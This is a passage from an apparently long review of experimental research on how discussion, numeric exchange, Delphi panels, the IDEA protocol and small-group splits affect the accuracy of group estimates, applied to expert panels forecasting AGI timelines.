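Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, asked 52 people 32 general knowledge questions and had them rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence had almost no correlation with error. Answers with the top rating were good or very good 80% of the time, but 39% of those rated 5 were bad or very bad. In a second experiment, 59 people saw another participant's answer and confidence rating before revising their own. Most kept their answer when they were more confident than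 the other participant. High confidence became a less reliable sign of accuracy after people had seen each other's answers.

An organiser who shows confidence ratings alongside forecasts may give more influence to people who are confident but no more accurate than others. Centola notes that more confident people can even be less accurate when a group shares a bias, which is when the group most needs correcting.

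### An average or the full list

An organiser running numeric exchange must decide whether to show every forecast or only a summary. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) compared the two options with 216 people in groups of twelve. The 42 questions ranged from the number of marbles in a jar to the number of stars in the Milky Way. After making a first estimate, each person received information on one to eleven of the others' answers. Some groups saw these answers as a list, either in order or shuffled, while others saw only their geometric mean and the number of answers it combined.

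Accuracy improved by about the same amount whether people saw an average or a list of answers, but they moved further towards an average. They moved further still when they knew that more answers lay behind the average, though this effect levelled off at around three to five answers. A list may be easier to ignore because it leaves disagreement visible. Since the gains in accuracy were similar, an organiser who also wants to preserve a spread of opinion has some reason to prefer the list.

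Jayles and colleagues also found that people gave more weight to others' answers when these were higher than their own. This could also explain why the more accurate students in Zürich were stubborn. The typical student's estimate was too low on all six questions, so students with high estimates tended to be more accurate. If people dislike revising downwards, those students would have resisted changing their estimates even if they didn't know they were right. On a question where most people started too high, the same habit would make the least accurate people the most stubborn. It is unclear whether the habit carries over to forecasts of years until AGI. If it does, numeric exchange would tend to push panels towards later dates, whether or not those dates are more accurate.

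### Letting people talk

In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015) had people discuss estimation questions in online chat groups. Becker cites the study as replicating the finding that individual error falls when people learn what others think. Typed chat removes tone of voice and physical presence, but people can still explain their reasoning, and a fast typist can still dominate the discussion.

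*The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (Minson, Mueller and Larrick, 2018) compared discussion in pairs with averaging the two people's separate estimates. When answers could range very widely, pairs who made separate estimates and then discussed them did better than the average of those estimates, mainly because they caught huge mistakes. When answers had natural limits, as percentages do, discussion did about as well as averaging. Pairs who started talking before either person had made an estimate did much worse on both kinds of question, because they considered too narrow a range of answers.

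In forecasts of AI timelines, dates can range much more widely than probabilities. If the findings for pairs carry over to panels, discussion can therefore help more when the organiser asks for dates. In either case, the experts should write down their first estimates before anyone speaks.

In *Wise Teamwork*, Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021) looked for a way to predict which discussions would make answers more accurate. They observed 969 face-to-face discussions in 211 teams, on questions about distances, historical dates and share prices. Discussion had mixed effects on accuracy, although participants nearly always expected it to help. It was more likely to help when a team's more accurate members had also been more confident beforehand. Silver and colleagues argue that this is because teams listen to their most confident members, which helps only if those members know more.

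The same condition decides whether stubbornness helps in numeric exchange, but discussion relies more on expressed confidence, which Moussaïd and colleagues found to be a poor guide to accuracy. An organiser could test the condition only on short-range AI questions, and the results might not hold for AGI forecasts.

The most striking result in favour of discussion comes from an experiment with 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires, which Joaquin Navajas and colleagues published in 2018. According to Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, everyone first wrote down answers to eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions for a minute each. Averaging the agreed answers of as few as four groups was more accurate than averaging the first estimates of the whole crowd.

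People in the Buenos Aires experiment talked only within their own group, so one group's mistake could not spread to the others. An organiser with twenty experts could copy this by splitting them into four groups and averaging the groups' answers. Becker notes, however, that no groups in the experiment exchanged written information, so it doesn't show whether exchanging numbers alone would have worked as well.

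### Facts that only one person knows

In principle, discussion should be most valuable when each member of a group knows something the others don't. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, devised a test of this called a hidden profile, in which the members' combined information favours one option but each member's own share favours another.

Groups of four chose between candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the main rival had four of each. When all four members read everything, 83% of groups chose A. In the hidden-profile version, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, a different two for each person. They all read the rival's four good points but only some of the four bad ones. The rival therefore looked better to each member, and only 24%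 of these groups chose A, although the members together had all the information they needed to see that A was stronger.

No amount of numeric exchange could reliably solve this problem. If the four members had rated the candidates and compared ratings, they would have found that everybody preferred the rival and become more certain of that choice. Discussion was the only way to bring A's good points together, but it usually failed to do so.

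Part of the reason is that a fact known to more members has more chances to be mentioned. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, while one known to a single member has only a 30% chance. Early preferences make the problem worse, because people tend to bring up facts that support what they already favour. Knowledge on an AI panel could easily be divided in this way, with one member who knows about chip supply, another who has seen unpublished results and a third who understands how slowly companies adopt new tools. Discussion lets them pool what they know, but the organiser may have to ask each of them directly for what the others are unlikely to have heard.

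### Why these results can't rank the formats

An organiser choosing between numeric exchange and discussion can't directly compare the gains in these experiments. Lorenz and colleagues scored the geometric mean of twelve students' answers to questions about Switzerland. Becker scored the mean and median of forty internet users' estimates about pictures, Minson and colleagues studied pairs, and Stasser and Titus counted choices between candidates. If discussion appears to produce the larger improvement, that may be because its groups faced questions with less accurate first estimates and so had more large errors to correct.

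The baselines differ too. In Becker's control groups, people became slightly more accurate just by thinking again, with individual error falling by 3%. Experimenters who only compare answers before and after contact will count this gain as an effect of the format. Almaatouq and colleagues pooled data from four datasets covering 2,885 people. Pooling afterwards can show which starting conditions favour centralised influence, but it can't make the original groups comparable in every other respect. For a fair comparison, experimenters have to give similar people the same questions and randomly assign them to talk or exchange numbers.

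## Laboratory tests of discussion against numeric exchange

Becker and colleagues ran such a comparison to test their theory. They recruited 4,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly assigned them to groups of 20 that either talked or exchanged numbers. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

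### Two hundred groups and ten questions

Each participant answered one question in one format and was paid according to accuracy. They had 60 seconds to read the question and give a first estimate, three minutes to interact with their group, and 30 seconds to give a final answer. The discussion groups spent the three minutes in a chatroom. In numeric exchange, participants saw a shuffled list of the other members' answers along with their average, and could then revise their own. They did this four times, so they gave five estimates in all, while discussion group members gave two.

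The questions covered crowdfunding campaigns, air travel, college spending, art auctions, armed conflict and gun violence. In one pair, participants learned that a monitoring project had recorded 841 attacks on civilians in Somalia in 2018, then estimated the figure for either Yemen (609) or Syria (1,501). Becker and colleagues pretested their questions to get a wide range of φ, the share of first estimates on the same side of the group mean as the truth. Pairs like this one, with one true answer above the reference number and one below it, probably helped widen that range.

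Ten groups answered each question in each format, for 100 trials of discussion and 100 of numeric exchange. φ was above one half in 49.5% of the trials and below it in 46.5%. In the older experiments that Becker and colleagues reanalysed, the figures were 63% and 29%, so a simple average of those results would make discussion look better than it would on a balanced set of questions.

For each trial, they recorded whether the group's mean ended up closer to the truth than it began, but not how much closer, so a tiny improvement scored the same as a large one.

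### On either side of one half

Across all questions, discussion improved the mean in 54% of trials and numeric exchange in 45%. Neither figure is clearly different from 50%, so an organiser who didn't know φ would learn little from the experiment. The next table splits the trials by φ and adds the same analysis of older data. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two formats were equally good.

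| | Discussion improved the mean | Numeric exchange improved the mean | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experiment, φ above 1/2 | 69% | 49% | 0.06 |
| New experiment, φ below 1/2 | 40% | 44% | 0.82 |
| Older data, φ above 1/2 | 66% | 63% | 0.59 |
| Older data, φ below 1/2 | 36% | 58% | below 0.01 |

All four comparisons go in the predicted direction, but each dataset gives reasonable support to only half of the claim. In the new experiment, discussion did better when φ was high: 36 of 52 discussions produced improvements, against 23 of 47 numeric exchanges. With so few trials, discussion's true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 40 percentage points. When φ was low, the formats were nearly tied, with improvements in 17 of 43 discussions and 22 of 50 numeric exchanges. That result is compatible with anything from a 25-point advantage for numeric exchange to a 15-point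 advantage for discussion.

In the older data, numeric exchange clearly did better when φ was low, but nobody had randomly assigned people to the two formats. All the discussions came from the chat experiment by Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, and all the numeric exchanges came from the Zürich experiment and two of Becker's network experiments. The questions and the participants were different, and either could explain the gap. The new experiment was meant to replace this kind of indirect comparison, but the comparison is still the best evidence that numeric exchange protects a group with a low φ.

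Becker and colleagues have good evidence that φ predicts whether discussion helps. Discussions were about 30 percentage points more likely to improve the mean when φ was high than when it was low, and this difference was clear in both datasets (P < 0.01). It is less certain that an organiser facing a low φ would do better by switching to numeric exchange. In a 2020 conference poster, *The Contingent Benefits of Group Discussion For Numeric Estimate Accuracy*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvat said without qualification that discussion is better when φ is above one half and numeric exchange is better when it is below, which is a stronger claim than their statistics support.

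Numeric exchange also looks less dependable than it did in the older data, where it improved the mean in 61% of trials. Becker and colleagues do not speculate about why it did worse this time, since the difference from 50% may be chance. They found that groups improved when their less accurate members revised more, as in the earlier network experiments. Perhaps more accurate people did not revise less on the new questions, as they usually do, or perhaps people paid less attention to the other answers.

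### The problem with ten questions

The hundred trials per format involve only ten questions. If high-φ questions happened to be easier to discuss, for example because somebody in the group was likely to know a relevant fact, discussion would do better on them for reasons unrelated to φ. A new set of ten questions might give a different result.

The tests in the table treat every trial as independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are if groups answering the same question tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose the correlation between those outcomes is only 0.1. Ten groups then carry about as much information as five independent ones:

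10 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 5.3

Regressions in Becker and colleagues' appendix, which predict improvement from the exact value of φ, partly address this worry. Judging by the fit statistics, those for the new experiment include a separate baseline for each question, so they compare groups that answered the same question but happened to start with different estimates. φ still predicted improvement, so differences between questions can't fully explain its effect.

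### φ matters for numeric exchange too

Becker and colleagues predicted that φ would matter for both formats, but more for discussion. The same regressions leave the second part of that prediction uncertain. When they split the trials at one half, the results seem to fit the prediction: in the new experiment, φ made a difference of about 30 points to discussion and 5 points to numeric exchange. But if φ mattered equally in both formats, a gap that large between the two effects would still turn up by chance about 8% of the time, even if all the trials were independent.

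Splitting the trials also discards information, because it treats a φ of 0.55 the same as one of 0.95. The two formats look much more alike in the regressions, which use the exact values. For each increase of 0.1 in φ, the odds of improvement in the new experiment rose by a factor of about 1.5 for discussion and 1.4 for numeric exchange. In the older data, the factors were about 1.6 and 1.75, so φ mattered slightly more for numeric exchange. All four effects were statistically significant.

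If φ predicts success in both formats, it is less useful for choosing between them. A low φ may then be a reason to avoid any contact that changes the group's mean.

φ can affect numeric exchange even if nobody becomes especially influential. Suppose the true answer is 100. Nineteen people give estimates that average 90, all of them below 130, and one person says 1,000. The mean is 135.5, and φ is 19/20. If the last person sees the other answers and drops to 500, while nobody else moves, the mean falls to 110.5. A single extreme answer has raised both φ and the chance of improvement, because people with extreme answers have the most reason to revise.

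The new experiment had no control groups, so it can't show how much of the improvement in either format came simply from having another try.

### Do talkative people steer the group?

According to the theory, φ matters in discussion because discussion concentrates influence. If so, φ should matter most in groups where a few people do most of the talking. To test this, Becker and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally people contributed. The coefficient is 0 when everybody sends the same number of messages and approaches 1 when one person sends them all.

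Becker and colleagues did not find clear evidence of the predicted pattern in either dataset. Their preregistered analysis had found it in the older data, but that analysis left out people who sent no messages, which can greatly change the Gini coefficient. If five people in a group of 20 send four messages each and the rest stay silent, the coefficient is 0 among the five and 0.75 among all 20. When the researchers included the silent members, the result was no longer significant. They had warned that the new experiment was too small to test this part of the theory properly.

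A simpler test gave a stronger result. In both datasets, discussion was significantly more likely to improve the mean when the most talkative person's first estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth. This fits the idea that talkative people pull the group towards their own estimates, but it would also happen to some extent if they had no special influence. When φ is 0.8, the most talkative person will usually be on the same side as the truth because most people are, and the group is more likely to improve anyway. The reported test can't separate the two explanations because it doesn't compare groups that have the same φ but whose most talkative members are on different sides.

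Talkativeness had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.01 in the older data and 0.05 in the new experiment). Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, found something similar in 125 chat groups of four. They ranked each group's members by accuracy and by confidence, and in both rankings people at each rank sent about a quarter of the messages on average. They conclude that a few dominant people did not drive the discussions, but the averages can't establish this, because each group could have had one dominant member who was equally likely to hold any rank. The result does support the assumption behind φ that the person who talks most is roughly a random member of the group.

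Counting messages only roughly measures influence, since one good argument can matter more than many trivial messages. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) shows that, in DeGroot's model, the size of the shift in a group's mean depends only on how unequal people's influence is and how strongly that influence correlates with their first estimates. A proper test would need to measure both. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six experiments, including this one, but could not test the role of influence directly because they could not determine from the data how much each person had.

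### Using the shape of the estimates instead

Almaatouq and colleagues tested a measure, R, that, unlike φ, an organiser can calculate from the first estimates alone. R compares how well a normal distribution and a log-normal one, which has a long right tail, fit the estimates. It is close to 0 if the normal distribution fits clearly better, close to 1 if the log-normal does, and 0.5 if they fit equally well.

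R can serve as a proxy for φ when a long right tail has pulled the mean too high, because most people's estimates, like the truth, are then below the mean.

Almaatouq and colleagues tested R on four experiments, in which 2,885 people in 99 groups answered 54 questions and produced 687 collective estimates. The log-normal distribution fitted better on most questions. Contact was more likely to improve a group's mean when R was higher. In their preprint's regression, the chance of improvement was about 45% when R was 0.5 and about 59% when it was 0.6.

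They also compared groups that had contact with groups that had none. In the preprint's model, contact changed the error of the mean by

2.52 − 4.97R

The effect is measured in standard deviations of the error, and a negative value means contact reduced the error. At an R of 0.4, contact increased the error by about half a standard deviation, and at 0.6 it reduced the error by about the same amount. The effect changes direction at almost exactly 0.5. The published version, which uses a slightly different model, has the same reversal.

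An organiser could apply this rule by collecting first estimates, calculating R and then deciding whether the experts should have any contact, but the evidence for a reversal depends on how Almaatouq and colleagues measured the shape of the estimates. They repeated the analysis with three other measures: skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is; kurtosis, which rises when there are more extreme values; and the Hill estimate, which measures how slowly the tail of a distribution thins out. All three predicted whether a group with contact would improve. Of the three, however, only the Hill estimate also showed the reversal. With skewness or kurtosis, contact reduced the error by about the same amount whatever the shape.

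It is hard to say which measure is more reliable. One extreme answer can change skewness and kurtosis a lot, so they may be too erratic to reveal a real reversal. R is steadier, but it compares only two distributions, and real estimates may resemble neither. Because the measures disagreed, an organiser has less reason to be confident in using R.

The small number of questions is a weakness here too, though a lesser one than in the head-to-head experiment. Every group that answered the same question gets the same R, so the 687 collective estimates provide only 54 values of R. The statistical model accounts for differences in performance between groups and between experiments, but not between questions. The reversal also depends on a comparison with groups that had no contact, which produced only 105 of the estimates.

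R also can't show whether the truth is above or below the mean. If a panel gives mostly early dates for AGI and a few very late ones, its R will be high, which suggests that contact should help. But φ will be low if AGI arrives later than the panel's mean date. Using R therefore means assuming that a mean raised by a few extreme estimates is too high.

### Contact is not the same as discussion

Almaatouq and colleagues compared groups with contact to groups without it, though their result can sometimes be mistaken for a comparison of discussion with numeric exchange. They reason that everyone has equal weight in the mean of the first estimates, so any contact can only make influence less equal. They therefore count every group with contact as centralised, including groups in which everybody saw the same number of others' answers and nobody could talk. Three of their four experiments used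 numeric exchange. A high R is evidence that some contact is better than none, but it doesn't show whether experts should talk or just compare numbers.

Becker and colleagues also took their older data from these four experiments. The two analyses address different questions, but they aren't independent confirmation that the starting estimates matter. Of these datasets, only the 4,000-person experiment involved randomly assigning people to the two formats.

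Both analyses measure the accuracy of the group's mean, but individual members can become more accurate even when the mean gets worse. Pilgrim and Becker found that estimates moved closer together in 90% of 2,236 trials. In both discussion and numeric exchange with equal connections, people who revised their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in groups whose mean became less accurate. This advantage disappeared only in star networks.

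People with the best records benefited about as often as everyone else. Pilgrim and Becker judged each person's record on other questions, so one lucky guess did not make someone count as an expert. But they divided people only into rough quarters, so a few exceptional forecasters could still have ended up worse off.

### Exchanging reasons or exchanging numbers

If 20 strangers take turns in a chatroom for three minutes, each has nine seconds to speak, which is enough to announce a number but not to explain much. Discussion may do better when people use it to reason together.

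Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment with 240 people in 60 chat groups of four. Half the groups watched a video with instructions to share their estimates and combine them however they liked. The others learned to break the question into parts, make a rough guess at each part and calculate a new answer. For instance, to estimate the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk, which has 206, a group might compare it to a 20-storey building with 10 to 15 steps per floor and get 200 to 300.

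Groups that broke the question down made smaller errors than groups that combined numbers, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (P = 0.04). Their answers beat 73% of their members' first estimates, compared with 63% for the groups that combined numbers. The advantage is modest and not very certain, but hard to explain with DeGroot's averaging model. When a group works out a new answer, that answer can fall outside the range of its members' first estimates.

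Breaking a question down also helps people who work alone. In another experiment, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues taught the method to 160 people, half of whom used it in groups of four and half by themselves. Both halves became more accurate, but those in groups improved more, so the method explains only part of the groups' improvement.

Neither experiment shows how discussion compares with anonymous numeric exchange, because the groups that combined numbers also talked. Both suggest that what people discuss matters, which a comparison of formats leaves out. An AI panel could break down its question in a similar way, by separately estimating how fast computing power will grow and how much of it AGI will need, but if everyone accepts the same mistaken breakdown, their forecasts will share its errors.

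*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports a similar result in language models. Groups of three small models from different companies estimated how many disks were in a jar, and groups that discussed the question were more accurate than groups whose members only saw each other's numbers. Groups made up of copies of one model gained nothing from discussion. The experiment compares the two formats directly, but it is weak evidence about people, who get tired, defend their reputations and don't all speak in turn.

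### What has happened since

Becker and colleagues last revised their working paper in March 2021, and no journal version or direct replication appears to have followed. The paper remains the main direct test of their claim about φ in people.

Becker has since become more doubtful that it captured real discussion. In a proposal on Manifund, a funding site for charitable projects, Becker argues that the results of the earlier chatroom experiments were mostly driven by "numeric anchoring effects", meaning that people relied on the numbers they saw instead of learning from each other's information. If that is right, the experiments show how groups behave when their members have little to teach each other, and the results may not apply to a panel of AI experts with different specialities.

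The proposed randomised trial would test whether discussion in a forecasting platform's comments section makes the combined forecast more accurate, perhaps with 100 people answering 40 questions each. Becker expects people who choose to forecast to exchange more real information than people doing paid online tasks. No results appear to have been published, so the evidence on committed forecasters must come from studies not designed to test φ.

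## Delphi panels, forecasting teams and mixed formats

Researchers were comparing Delphi panels with meetings decades before anyone proposed φ. In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) found that Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, it was more accurate five times, less accurate once and tied twice.

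The evidence that Delphi beats simple averaging looks fairly solid. If Delphi had no real advantage, it would win at least twelve of fourteen decided comparisons less than 1% of the time. The evidence that it beats meetings is much weaker. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropped two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, which left Delphi with three wins, one loss and two ties. Any such tally also gives trivial and large wins equal weight. Rowe and Wright themselves warn that laboratory Delphis varied in how much the panellists knew and what feedback they received, so the counts combine studies of numeric exchange with studies in which panellists also shared written reasons.

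### Estimate, talk, estimate

The early case for discussion comes from an experiment that Gustafson, Shukla, Delbecq and Walster published in 1973. People learned somebody's height or weight and judged how much more likely that person was to be a man than a woman. According to Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, the researchers compared four kinds of group:

- Some people estimated alone, with no contact.
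- Delphi groups estimated, received feedback and estimated again.
- Discussion groups talked, and then each member estimated privately.
- Estimate-talk-estimate groups did the same, except that each member also wrote down a private estimate before the talking began.

The estimate-talk-estimate groups were the most accurate and the Delphi groups the least. The two kinds of group that talked differed only in whether members first wrote down a private estimate, so doing this seems to have helped, as it did for the pairs that Minson and colleagues studied.

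Participants in this Delphi probably saw each other's numbers but not the reasons behind them. Boje and Murnighan (1978), in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, mention no feedback except the other members' responses, and report that second estimates were no better than the first and sometimes worse. The experiment may therefore show only that discussion beat numeric exchange on this task, not that it beats Delphi in general.

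The advantage shrank when other researchers tested for it. Seaver describes two experiments from 1975 with similar kinds of group. Gough's used general knowledge questions, and estimate-talk-estimate did best by a small margin. Fischer's had groups predict students' grades, and the format made virtually no difference. Fischer suspected that Gustafson and colleagues had got their earlier result because they scored ratios. Odds of 100 to 1 are twice odds of 50 to 1, but the corresponding probabilities, 99% and 98%, barely differ.

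### When Delphi panels also exchange reasons

Boje and Murnighan tested 324 students in groups of three, seven or eleven. The questions included the diameter of Jupiter and the number of dollar bills in a pound. In the Delphi groups, each member saw everyone's estimates, with one fact or reason for each. Other groups met face to face and alternated between private estimates and short discussions. A third set of students reconsidered their estimates twice on their own, and the researchers averaged their answers.

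The face-to-face groups were significantly less accurate than either of the others, and the average of people working alone was slightly better than Delphi. Some participants tried to sway their group by mentioning an astronomy course or experience of handling money in a bank. The people who had met face to face gave their method the highest ratings for effectiveness. The study is weak evidence against discussion in general, because it used only four questions and the researchers drew the "groups" of solitary students repeatedly from the same pool of 70. But it does show how poorly participants can judge whether a discussion has worked.

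Seaver's own experiment is more informative about influence. Ten groups of four, mostly graduate students, each answered different sets of questions in five formats: no contact, Delphi with written reasons, a spoken round of reasons without debate, estimate-talk-estimate, and discussion until the group agreed. Seaver scored questions with two possible answers on a scale where a perfect forecaster gets 1 and someone who always says 50% gets 0.5.

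| | Before contact | After contact |
|---|---|---|
| Typical individual | 0.494 | 0.541 |
| Average of the group's probabilities | 0.562 | 0.577 |

Contact between group members improved individuals' estimates considerably, but averaging their first estimates gave most of the same gain. The small further improvement from contact was not statistically reliable, and it disappeared when Seaver combined the probabilities with a geometric mean instead. The format a group used made little difference to its score.

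Contact also made the groups' probabilities more extreme without making them correspondingly more accurate. Before contact, the averaged probabilities matched people's actual accuracy quite well, but afterwards they matched it less well. If an AI panel moves from 60% to 85% on AGI by 2040 after a good discussion, its members may have learned something or only become more confident.

The formats did differ in how much disagreement remained. The spread of individual judgments fell by 25% after Delphi, 27% after estimate-talk-estimate and 53% after discussion to consensus. So a group that talks face to face can keep about as much of its disagreement as an anonymous panel does, as long as it doesn't have to reach consensus.

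Graefe and Armstrong's experiment is the most favourable of these to Delphi. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 small groups, which answered ten questions such as what share of Americans were 65 or over in 2000, given the share in 1900. Their Delphi had two rounds, and each member saw everyone's estimates, ranges and comments before the second. The fourth format was a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay according to the true answer, so the price serves as the group's estimate. Traders see prices but no reasons, which makes the market a minimal form of numeric exchange.

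| Format | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi with comments | 5.62 |
| Estimate-talk-estimate | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 |

The ranking favors Delphi, but the differences between the four formats were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only format that clearly beat the average of its members' first estimates. That comparison is not quite fair, because Graefe and Armstrong took the mean of the first estimates and the median of the final ones. Some of the improvement could come from switching to the median.

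These students had no bosses in the room and little specialist knowledge to pool. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured formats to outperform meetings by a wider margin when rank matters and people know different things, as on most AI panels. That is plausible, but their experiment could not test it.

### Teams in a forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project ran a much longer test, on events that had not yet happened. It was one of five university-based research groups competing in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of contact with other forecasters. In the first year, some forecast alone, some worked alone but saw the distribution of other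 people's forecasts, and others joined teams of up to 25 who could share news, arguments and forecasts on a website. Another group traded in prediction markets.

This comes close to the three formats an organiser of AI forecasts has to choose from. The questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011, stayed open for about three months on average, and forecasters could update their answers at any time. The project graded forecasts with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome, and a forecaster who always says 50% on a yes-or-no question gets 0.5.

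People who saw others' numbers were more accurate than people who worked alone, and team members were more accurate still. Both differences were highly significant. The table gives first-year Brier scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month, averaged over the project's three training conditions.

| | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
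| Alone | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Saw others' numbers | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

In the first week, teams had hardly any advantage over people who saw only numbers. Their lead grew later, perhaps because there was more news to find and share by then. A panel forecasting AGI decades ahead looks more like a team in its first week, with plenty of arguments but little new evidence to settle the question. If so, the tournament's main result may overstate how much a single discussion would add to numeric exchange. The second year is slightly more favorable to discussion, since teams already had a clear lead over solitary forecasters in the first week, but that year had no numbers-only condition.

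The teams sometimes failed together. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill somebody in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Teams with training scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Those scores correspond to constant forecasts of roughly 15% and 19%, so the teams were only slightly more confident that nobody would be killed.

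### What else the teams had

The teams differed from the other forecasters in more than discussion. Mellers and colleagues gave them extra training in how to explain forecasts, criticise one another constructively and maintain high standards of evidence. Team members could also see how their team ranked against others. They attempted fewer questions and updated their forecasts slightly more often. The teams' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the timing and number of forecasts, but no adjustment can separate the effect of discussion from that of the extra training.

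Members who commented more tended to be more accurate, which suggests that the exchange itself helped. But the correlation was only about 0.2, and people who put more work into forecasting would probably both comment more and do better anyway. The significance tests also treat forecasters as independent, although teammates read the same posts. Medical Xpress (2015) reports about twenty teams, with an advantage of about 10% over people working alone. Twenty teams is a respectable sample but much smaller than several hundred forecasters, so the repeated result in the second year is more reassuring than the tiny P values.

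A more serious gap for an organiser is that these scores measure the average accuracy of individuals. Individuals can become more accurate while the average forecast stays the same, as happened in Zürich and, more or less, in Seaver's groups.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports how well combined forecasts from more than 2,400 participants predicted 261 events. Prediction markets beat the simple mean of forecasts that people submitted directly. Team forecasts beat the markets, but only after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined probabilities for over- or underconfidence. An organiser asking about AGI could also favour recent forecasts, but the other two adjustments require a track record.

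The project's most impressive figure is even weaker evidence about the effect of teamwork. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best method beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%, but that method combined teams with training, the selection of good forecasters and statistical techniques. In the second year, the project also put the top 2% of forecasters into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. They did far better than everyone else, but they had been selected for their performance and updated their forecasts about five times as often as ordinary team members.

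Teamwork may have reduced bias, which averaging cannot remove, according to one analysis. The blog Commoncog quotes Ville Satopää, who analysed the project's data with a statistical model, as finding that teamwork reduced bias and random noise and increased the information in people's forecasts. Neither training nor membership of an elite team seemed to reduce bias. Averaging already removes much of the noise, so the main reasons to let people talk would be the lower bias and the extra information.

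### The IDEA protocol

Members of Good Judgment teams talked freely but submitted their own forecasts, which statisticians then combined. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) turns that combination into a short procedure, and is essentially estimate-talk-estimate for expert panels. On an AGI panel it would work like this:

1. Each expert looks into the question and privately gives a first estimate.
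2. The experts compare estimates and discuss the reasons and evidence behind them.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

The private estimate at the start gives everyone a position before the most confident person speaks. Because the final estimate is also private, an unconvinced expert can still disagree without holding up the meeting.

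Suppose five experts think AGI is 5, 8, 10, 12 and 40 years away, with a mean of 15. The expert who said 40 is senior and argues well. If the panel has to agree on a figure, it might settle on 30 to get finished. If the experts instead give second estimates privately, perhaps two are partly persuaded and move from 8 to 14 and from 10 to 16, while the others stay where they are. The mean then rises only to 17.4, and the median rises from 10 to 14.

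Private estimates protect against people going along with a view they don't believe, but not against a bad argument that sincerely persuades them. If all four of the others had believed the senior expert, their private estimates would have reflected that belief. Seaver's figures suggest that this matters less than it might, since most of the disagreement remained after discussion without forced agreement. The protocol also can't make people share facts that only they know, so hidden profiles remain a problem.

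IDEA seems to offer the best balance for a small panel. It allows as much discussion as a meeting, takes little more to run, and still lets each expert set one of the numbers in the average. The student experiments don't show that it is more accurate than a good Delphi with written reasons, and Delphi has the advantage of hiding who said what.

### Many small groups

Navajas and colleagues limited influence differently in their Buenos Aires experiment, by having people talk in groups of five. The average of a few groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd. In a crowd of more than 5,000, individual errors should mostly have cancelled out before anyone spoke, so discussion must have removed some of the shared error or thrown out absurd answers that were distorting the mean.

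Splitting a panel into smaller groups limits how far any one person can move the final figure. Suppose a panel has twenty experts, and in any discussion the group's mean moves a third of the way towards its central member's estimate, as in the star networks.

| | Largest influence of one person on the final mean | As precise as the average of |
|---|---|---|
| One discussion among 20 | 37% | about 6 people who never spoke |
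| Four discussions among 5, then averaged | 12% | about 14 people who never spoke |

The last column assumes that the experts' private errors are independent and equally large, which is optimistic for people who read the same papers. Even if one person completely dominates each small group, nobody has more than a quarter of the influence.

The drawback of separate groups is that evidence reaches only the group where somebody mentions it. If one of the twenty experts knows about a bottleneck in chip production, the four others in that group hear about it and the remaining fifteen do not. The organiser can reduce this loss by putting one hardware specialist, one economist and so on in each group, but small AI panels often won't have several of each. Eight experts could form two groups of four, though a dominant person in either group could then control up to half of the result.

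### Letting an algorithm choose who sees whom

An organiser working online can also change the links between people as their estimates change. Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks*, tried three ways of doing this in networks of sixteen people who were forecasting probabilities:

- The *mean-extreme* algorithm checks which side of 50% the group's mean is on. If it is above, the three people with the lowest forecasts see the highest one. If it is below, the three with the highest forecasts see the lowest. This pulls the people furthest from the group's view towards it.
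- The *polarise* algorithm hides everyone else's forecasts from the highest and lowest forecasters, so that neither has a reason to move, and shows each of their forecasts to two people near the middle. This keeps disagreement alive.
- The *scheduling* algorithm ignores the forecasts and puts people in a new pair each round, never with the same partner twice.

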